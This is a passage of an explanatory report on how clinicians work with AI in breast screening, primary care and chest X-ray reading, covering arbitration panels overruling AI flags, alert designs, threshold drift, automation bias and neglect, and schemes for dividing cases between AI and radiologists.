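In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), real panels made those decisions. The study drew on 50,000 women from two London screening centers, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. It compared the two original human readers with the first human reader plus Google's AI. When a center's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers decided the case afresh. The 22 readers made 8,732 such decisions. They saw the woman's current and earlier mammograms, then the first readers' notes and, in the AI arm, boxes around the areas the AI had found suspicious.

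The table shows the share of cancers flagged by at least one first-stage reader, and the share still marked for recall after arbitration:

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screens | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
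| At the next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

Before arbitration, the human reader and AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, more than twice as many as two human readers had. The arbitration panel's decisions removed most of that lead, and the overall advantage shrank from almost ten percentage points to 1.2 (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2).

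Panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Eighty of these women had interval or next-round cancers. The AI had flagged about 105 such cancers, so the panels dismissed roughly three-quarters of them. They also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, or 74%. So for cancers that the original screening had missed, panels were about as likely to dismiss a correct AI flag as a false one. They did far better with the cancers that the original screening had found, overruling the AI on only 13.

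Often the panel had little reason to agree. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of them the AI had boxed the wrong place. A panel that looked inside the box and saw healthy tissue was right about what it saw. In 24 cases the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, and in 20 it had marked the cancer along with at least one false area. (The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one of them.)

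Earlier mammograms probably mattered too. Panels had them for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the AI-arm cases they judged. A spot that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless to a radiologist, who also knows the AI hasn't compared the images. The AI also showed its boxes without a score or explanation, so a panel couldn't tell a near-certain flag from a borderline one.

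Panels should not simply defer to the AI. Accepting every flag they rejected would have meant recalling 2,307 more healthy women to find at most 93 more cancers, or about 25 healthy women for each cancer. In the human arm, there was one cancer for every five to six recalls. Some of the 93 might also have been too small for further tests to confirm at the time. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier scans, reducing its false marks, showing its confidence and telling readers how its past flags turned out. They also raise the possibility of recalling women directly when the AI is very confident. That would prevent some cancers from being dismissed, but it would remove the human check that kept false alarms down.

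Using AI as one of the two readers cut total reading time by 36% at one center and 44% at the other, with sensitivity and specificity noninferior to those of two human readers. Arbitration increased at both centers, but much more at the one that arbitrated only disagreements, where the number of arbitrated cases rose from 891 to 2,158. At the center that already arbitrated every proposed recall, it rose by 22%.

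### Why simulated arbitration overstates the gain

Researchers running a simulation must assume how arbitration would have decided cases that no panel judged. The most generous assumption is that arbitration keeps every cancer that either reader flagged. On the London figures, the human and AI would then be counted as finding 65.4% of cancers, but real panels kept 49.2%.

Using the success rate of ordinary arbitration gives a more realistic estimate, but it is still too high. In the human arm, panels kept 86% of the cancers that reached them or went straight to recall. Applying that rate to the AI arm predicts a sensitivity of about 56%, eight points higher than with two human readers, but the actual gain was 1.2 points. The rate doesn't apply because the AI sends panels a different mix of cancers. Most cancers flagged by people are visible enough for people to agree on, but two readers have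 already examined and cleared many of the extra ones the AI flags.

The two studies with real panels had similar results. ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more cancers with AI than without it, and Warren and colleagues found 2% to 3% more, which could be due to chance. Both figures are far below the 18% to 20% in the simulation. Panels might get better at using the AI's flags with practice, since only one of the 22 London readers had used AI before. The London readers also knew that no patient's care depended on their decisions. But the Stockholm panels were deciding about real patients, and they too dismissed most of what only the AI had flagged.

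### A threshold that stopped fitting

The load on panels depends heavily on the score at which the AI flags a scan. This threshold can easily be set wrong, as Kelly and colleagues found when they ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. The system read 9,266 women's scans without affecting their care. The researchers had set the thresholds using data from around 2016.

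Within about two weeks it was clear that the AI was flagging far too many women. It would have recalled 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. In live use, the extra cases would have gone to arbitration. The researchers chose new thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. This worked at the first service, where the AI flagged 6.7% and the first reader 4.7%. At the second, the AI still flagged 10.0%, compared with the first reader's 4.7%.

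The AI was as good as before at scoring breasts with cancer higher than healthy ones, but a given score no longer indicated the same likelihood of cancer. Newer equipment was one likely reason. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers' specificity had also risen over the years, widening the gap between them and the AI.

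A screening program can spot this sort of drift quickly because recall rates are available at once. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to spot because the two services found only 73 cancers during the whole deployment, and missed cancers may take years to appear. Even ScreenTrustCAD, which set its threshold on scans from the same hospital and one other, overshot its target of a 2% gain in detection. Kelly and colleagues recommend setting thresholds locally, introducing AI in phases and monitoring it continuously. The NHS would also have to change its rules, which require two human readers, and its screening software. The software couldn't record the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't supply.

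### The EDITH trial

A much larger trial, EDITH, began in November 2026. Led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick, it is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 UK screening sites. At least one radiologist will read every scan, and if the results are good enough, some scans may need only one in future, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. When the government announced the trial in 2025, the plan was to test five AI products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. ScreenTrustCAD and the London studies tested only one each.

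The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the start of recruitment for the trial but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

According to the University of Warwick, the EDITH trial will compare three groups, and people will make the final decisions through standard arbitration. Its main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, so a cancer that the AI flags but a panel dismisses won't count as detected. The researchers will follow the women for another four years, which is long enough to see which of the dismissed findings were early cancers.

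## AI checks the doctor after the decision

In London and Stockholm, panels had to settle disagreements between the AI and a colleague's reading. A disagreement can instead go straight back to the radiologist who read the scan.

The largest test of this is PRAIM, which ran inside Germany's breast screening program from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. In the German program, two radiologists read each scan, and any scan that either finds suspicious goes to a consensus conference.

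The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tags a little over half of all scans as "normal", and radiologists can see the tag in their worklist before they open the scan. It also picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist calls one of these normal, an alert shows her the suspicious area, and she can change her decision or keep it. She gets no AI output for the scans in between.

### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

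The design comes from an idea called decision referral, which Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested on past German scans. The AI gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. Below a low threshold it decides the scan is normal, above a high threshold it decides the scan is suspicious, and it refers everything else to the radiologist. On scans from two screening sites that the AI had not trained on, the results were:

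| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

(Sensitivity here is the share of the cancers that screening had found, so it leaves out interval cancers.)

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall, but the two combined did better than either alone. The AI made most of its mistakes on scans with middling scores, which go to the radiologist under decision referral. On the scans it was confident about, it was more accurate than the radiologists. It also correctly cleared 63% of the scans as normal, so the radiologist didn't have to read them.

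Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every normal tag and every alert. With Vara's product, radiologists decide whether to accept each one, so PRAIM could show how they actually respond.

### What the alerts found

The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. The AI rated 3,959 of their scans suspicious enough for an alert. For 1,726 of these, the radiologist had already called the scan suspicious, so no alert appeared. Radiologists saw the other 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

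Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the other direction, sending 8,032 scans to a consensus conference despite the normal tag:

| | Alert after a "normal" reading | Consensus despite a normal tag |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 3 | 95 |

The alerts were worth a second look, since one in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Overriding the normal tag was much less productive. It accounted for 16% of the AI group's recalls and 1% of its cancers, though it still led to a diagnosis for 20 women.

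The second radiologist may have flagged some of the 204 cancers without the alerts, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that screening would have missed them. The number of cancers among the 1,156 rejected alerts is unknown, and the researchers plan to look for them in two to three years of follow-up.

Overall, screening in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, which met the study's noninferiority margin of 10%. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 23 of 76 (30%) in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM.

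### Radiologists chose which scans to read with AI

PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software. Some read the normal-tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because Vara's viewer lacked a synchronized zoom for part of the study and annotations didn't transfer well between programs, which was awkward in consensus conferences.

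As a result, 59.4% of the scans in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had more cancers to find, which would make the AI look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to deal with this. They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group, and little to those from radiologists who nearly always or hardly ever used the AI. The weighting changed the results a good deal:

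| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The recall result depends entirely on the weighting, which turns 16% more recalls into 2.5% fewer. The AI group had more of the easy scans, so correcting for the normal tags should raise its relative recall rate. The reversal must therefore come mostly from the correction for who read the scans. Apparently the radiologists who used the AI most also recalled the most women. It is legitimate to correct for that, but this isn't enough evidence to claim that AI doesn't increase recalls.

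The detection result may also still be biased. The weighting accounts only for whether a scan had a normal tag. Among scans without one, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancers to find. (These figures are unweighted, and differences between sites could explain the gap.) The researchers checked their method by replacing the AI with a placebo in the analysis, and found an average effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They concluded that no confounding remained. But the test relied on all the assumptions of their model, so it couldn't detect selection that the model leaves out.

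The alert counts allow a rough check without weighting. The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts can have raised detection by at most about 14% over the control group's rate. The estimated gain of one per 1,000 is a little higher. The difference could be due to chance or remaining bias, or radiologists may have paid more attention to scans that lacked a normal tag. The alerts very probably increased detection, but the estimated 17.6% increase may be somewhat too high.

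### The normal tag is not a silent check

The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with no AI output, and 99 seconds for scans in the alert category. The researchers could measure times only in the AI group, so they can't show that the AI saved any time. Scans with nothing suspicious on them are quicker to read with or without AI.

In a simulation, leaving the normal-tagged scans unread cut the number of scans to read by 56.7%. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, because the AI group lost only the 20 cancers found on those scans. Recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. Reading time would fall by less, about 45%, because normal-tagged scans took a mean of 39 seconds to read and the others took 67. Like AITIC, the simulation can't show how many interval cancers would follow.

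Alexander Katalinic, PRAIM's senior author, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for scans tagged normal. That would be close to what MASAI did.

Unlike the alert, the normal tag is visible before the radiologist reads the scan, so it could make her less careful. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. Their data allow a crude test of whether it also led radiologists to miss cancers. In the control group, screening found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI considered normal. At that rate, it would have found about 36 among the 154,891 such scans in the AI group, but it found 20.

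Automation bias would produce this pattern, and the 16 missing cancers would then be a small loss to weigh against the 204. But the difference is only slightly larger than chance would easily explain. Radiologists may also have switched to their usual software when they saw something worrying on a normal-tagged scan, which would have moved any cancer on that scan to the control group. And the AI group recalled slightly more women with normal-tagged scans than the control group did (12 versus 11 per 1,000), which doesn't suggest that the radiologists had stopped checking those scans carefully.

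### Sending the disagreement to a colleague

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes a US version in which a second person makes the check. In this study, called ASSURE, one radiologist read each scan. If the radiologist didn't recall a woman but the AI rated her scan suspicious enough to review, a breast imaging specialist also looked at it. If the specialist agreed with the AI, they gave their opinion to the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

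Only 8% of the 208,891 scans needed this extra review. Compared with an earlier period at the same practices, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 scans and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about six extra recalls per extra cancer. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the review, because it was a before-and-after comparison and the first radiologist could also see the AI's marks while reading.

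### Alerts during a consultation

AI Consult applies the same idea to general medicine. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised internship. Whenever an officer completes part of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing.

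One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and would normally have sent the child home. She credits the tool with prompting a referral, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda got to this design by trial and error. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

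Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the officers in each clinic access to the tool. Doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which meant one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

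The tool had much less effect in the first month, when the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, neither statistically significant. Officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the control group, where the software ran without showing its output. Penda responded by appointing a champion at each clinic, coaching officers and showing them how their own rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%. Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout for the larger effect. Engineers had also fixed slow responses and alerts that didn't reliably appear, and those fixes probably contributed.

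Officers also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. But a tool meant to interrupt only for serious problems was still interrupting in more than a third of visits. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without.

### Better records, but no clear benefit to patients

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it. The error ratings came from written records, and the AI had been prompting officers to write fuller ones.

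A separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, mainly measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

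After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjusted and raw figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but expecting an effect that large was optimistic. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Detecting modest changes in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

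Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's records and were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Several things could explain why this didn't clearly help patients. Most primary care patients get better anyway, so few treatment errors lead to a failure within two weeks. The trial also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

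Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The reviewers thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. Because so few alerts were bad, most of these must have been automation neglect, with officers failing to act fully on good advice. In this trial, Penda added no incentives to use the tool.

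The written record may also be a poor measure of care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the examining doctor's. The model gave feedback on every plan, averaging 3.75 recommendations per patient, so the workers had far more to review than a radiologist who gets an occasional alert.

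### What a silent check gives up

An AI check after the doctor's decision can't save the time spent making it. MASAI cut readings by 44%, whereas any saving in PRAIM has to come from the normal tag. An alert that appears only after a "normal" reading also can't prevent a false alarm or catch cancers that both the radiologist and the AI miss.

In return, the doctor forms her first opinion unaided, as she does when AI is an independent reader. The evidence for how much this helps comes from experiments that vary the order of the two opinions. The AI can still influence her, because she may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. But a silent check limits the damage an inaccurate AI can do. If the AI fails to raise an alert, she still has her own reading, and if it raises a false one, she can reject it.

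The same freedom lets doctors reject correct alerts. Penda got officers to resolve more alerts by measuring how often each officer left them unresolved and coaching those who did so most. A screening program could do the same with rejected alerts, but it would need to know which of them were correct. For many of the 1,156 in PRAIM, finding out will take years of follow-up.

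## Radiologists who see the AI's estimate while they read

An AI assistant shows the radiologist its estimate while she is reading, so she has to combine that estimate with her own judgment of the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how well radiologists do this with chest X-rays. They first circulated the study in 2023, and their AI dates from 2019. But the mistakes they found were in how the radiologists used the AI, so a newer model would not automatically remove them.

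### 227 radiologists and 324 patients

The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, uses only the chest X-ray to estimate the probability of each of 14 findings. Radiologists normally also see the patient's clinical history, which in this study consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers tested all four combinations of showing or withholding the AI's probabilities and the history.

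Of the 227 radiologists, 159 read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. These repeat readings showed how each radiologist's opinion of a case changed when she saw the AI's estimate.

Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to read every case with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with experts. The error in a radiologist's estimate was its distance from the panel's verdict, so an estimate of 30% for a finding the panel considered absent had an error of 0.30. The main analysis covered two broad findings,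 airspace opacity (something other than air filling part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking cases with a finding above cases without one. A statistical formula that combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's unaided estimate was better than 86% of them. The radiologists evidently had information that the AI didn't have, and someone who used both well would have gained a lot.

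Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly change their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists took about 4% longer to read with the AI, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

The average showed little change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's estimate reduced the radiologists' error when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, but increased their error and led to more wrong decisions when the probability was in the middle of the range. A person who used the information correctly would give an uninformative estimate little weight, and on average should never do worse for having seen it.

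### How to combine two opinions about one image

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian reader, who follows the rules of probability exactly. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Their model of how a radiologist reaches her final opinion is:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the finding, before she sees the AI's estimate. *L* is the strength of the AI's evidence: how many times more common that estimate is among patients with the finding than among those without it. *b* and *d* are the weights she gives to the AI's evidence and her own. Both are 1 for a Bayesian reader. She shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger.

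*L* is the difficult part because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, so her opinion already reflects much of what the AI has picked up. The Bayesian reader allows for this by calculating *L* only among cases that look the same to her. A reader who forgets about the overlap calculates it among all patients, as if the AI had examined something she hadn't seen.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the radiologist estimates this patient's chance at 40%, and the AI's estimate is 20%. The AI's odds (0.25) are 2.25 times the odds for an average patient (0.11). If the AI's evidence were unrelated to hers, its estimate should raise her own even though it is lower, because multiplying her odds (0.67) by 2.25 gives 1.5, or a 60% chance.

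That would make sense if the AI had run a separate blood test, but it rated the same shadow and found it less suspicious than she did. Suppose the finding was present in 30% of past patients whom she put at 40% and the AI put at 20%. Then the right estimate is 30%, and the AI's estimate should have lowered hers.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 20% | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
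| Allows for the overlap (Bayesian) | 30% |
| Treats it as independent, full weight | 60% |
| Treats it as independent, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 | 46% |

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in the last row for real radiologists. They used the repeat readings to work out what a Bayesian would have concluded from each pair of estimates, then tested which version of the formula best described what the radiologists did. The version in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted much better than the versions in which they allowed for it. According to that version, radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent, and also gave it only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were. In the example, underweighting the AI's evidence limits the error caused by treating it as independent.

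Automation neglect can't explain the results by itself. A radiologist who worked out *L* correctly but gave it too little weight would still move in the right direction, just not far enough, so the AI could only help her. Ignoring the overlap can send her too far or the wrong way. The researchers sorted the repeat readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the update, before any underweighting:

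| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The improvement in the first row and the losses in the other two almost exactly cancel out. The model predicts the right direction in all three rows but much smaller changes, such as −0.018 in the first. One reason for the difference may be that the sorting depends on the radiologist's unaided reading. An unusually poor reading is likely to put a case in the first row, and a second reading would probably have been better even without AI.

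The researchers had not registered this model in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the lack of an average gain, which doesn't depend on the model. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that fear of being sued makes radiologists raise their estimates but never lower them. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Open distrust doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate.

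Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, have since built a general theory around the same mistake. In their theory, whether AI helps or harms depends on how capable it is and how much of its information the person already has.

### Giving the whole case to one or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's estimate with their own judgment, a hospital could instead have either the AI or a radiologist handle each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options: AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its estimate helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its estimate. Combining the two was therefore the best choice in few cases, and it saved no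 time.

The best split depends on how costly a missed finding is. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and the AI's at nothing. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are very costly, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. The split with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 per case in radiologists' time compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided. Bayesian radiologists would share many more cases with the AI, so the recommendation depends on training being unable to fix radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's estimate, which the experiment didn't test.

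Two of the researchers later developed a general method for designing such splits in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The method mainly requires measuring how often people are right when they see each level of AI confidence. Suppose the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure. If people who see that estimate are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide those cases alone. If the AI is 60% sure and people who see its estimate are right 75% of the time, people should decide.

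They tested the method on members of the public who checked whether statements were true. The best design automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. Hiding the estimate made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from deciding who handled which case. A second round tested five designs, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

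The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason. They weighed its evidence about right but were overconfident in their own. Training that teaches people how good the AI is won't help much if the main problem is that they overestimate their own judgment.

The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers later estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still give people some cases but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. Radiologists might remain useful for longer than amateur fact-checkers because they have the patient's history, but they would lose that advantage if the AI could read the history too.

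### Experience doesn't show who will benefit

A hospital might instead give AI only to the radiologists it helps. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to identify them, using 140 radiologists from the same experiment and 15 findings. They measured errors on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all findings, AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4, and unaided errors were roughly 6 to 14 points. For the question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6. Some of this spread is noise, since most of these radiologists read only 30 cases with AI and 30 without.

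Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists benefited. Neither did skill, when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, a strong but false link appeared between skill and benefit. This can happen because a radiologist who happens to do badly on her unaided cases looks less skilled than she is, and her return to normal then looks like help from the AI.

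This is a reason to be wary of small studies in which beginners gain the most. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 test, radiologists with little experience improved most when they had AI help. But the whole group improved only from 181 to 188 correct diagnoses out of 240, which could easily be chance.

The AI's own accuracy better predicted whether its estimates helped. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the experts', and rose by 17 when it was more than 80 points off. The AI was that far off in only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in which it was within 20 points. Still, the radiologists had trouble telling good estimates from bad ones. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test this more directly.

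In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked again at all 227 radiologists, considering together their unaided accuracy and how closely their average confidence matched it. Martin found that among equally accurate radiologists, those with more realistic confidence gained more from AI. Among those with equally realistic confidence, the less accurate gained more.

The differences were around half a percentage point, about the same as the average gain in his analysis, where accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6%. Neither was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, and the one for realistic confidence also lost significance with another common measure of calibration. The evidence is too weak a basis for deciding who should get AI, but it fits the finding that the fact-checkers were overconfident. Yu and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of testing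 each radiologist with and without the AI on a realistic set of cases.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of both chest X-ray papers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol took the argument to radiologists in a 2025 editorial. They argued that AI and radiologists should divide the work instead of sharing each judgement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, sets out their three models:

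- **AI first:** the AI does an early part of the work, such as collecting the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI does complementary work, such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

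Only case allocation follows from the chest X-ray experiment. The other two models divide up tasks that the experiment didn't include, and they don't always keep the opinions separate. One of the editorial's suggested uses of the AI-first model is to have AI review a trauma center's chest X-rays overnight. If the radiologist then reads them with the AI's results in front of her, she is back to combining two opinions about one image. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that in practice the boundaries between the models will "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. (It also notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a company called a2z Radiology AI.)

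Case allocation also has practical problems. Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI gives a confident estimate that the lungs are clear but an uncertain one for the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, which removes most of the saving. Agarwal and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would read the same way whichever cases they received. A radiologist who knows she gets only cases with uncertain AI estimates may expect more disease and read differently.

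In a summary of research on such systems, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the leading method for assigning cases may need a human verdict on every past case, which hospitals often don't have. The method also doesn't account for how many cases the staff can handle or for changing conditions. The London screening services ran into the second problem when a threshold set on old mammograms flagged far too many women.

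The strongest evidence against completely separating the roles comes from breast screening. MASAI and AITIC both combined allocation with assistance, and both found more cancers than ordinary double reading.

The radiologists reading chest X-rays saw only probabilities, such as "20%", and had to guess what the AI had responded to. A mark on the image would have given them something to check. The lack of marks may partly explain why assistance looks better in the screening trials, though the diseases, software and measures of success also differed. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs before hospitals adopt any of their models.

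### What happened over five years in a hospital system

In the experiment, radiologists used an unfamiliar AI for only a few dozen cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows nearly 400 radiologists in an American health system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans that doctors have ordered because they suspect one. It moves flagged scans to the front of the queue and shows an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area. But the radiologist had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so in practice the AI was mostly an assistant.

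In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then leveled off. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The high initial rate is consistent with radiologists giving the AI too little weight, as they did in the experiment. The fall suggests that the weights estimated in the experiment may describe people who are new to a tool. Radiologists still differed widely after five years, when some rejected about half of the positive results. As in the chest X-ray study, experience didn't explain the differences.

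Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right. They may have stopped checking it as carefully. Or they may have felt pressure to agree, since a missed clot that the AI had flagged would look bad in court. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no independent diagnoses to show which flags were correct.

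A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, and 80 of the flags are right. In the first year a radiologist rejects 30 flags, and later she rejects 12:

| | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 74 |
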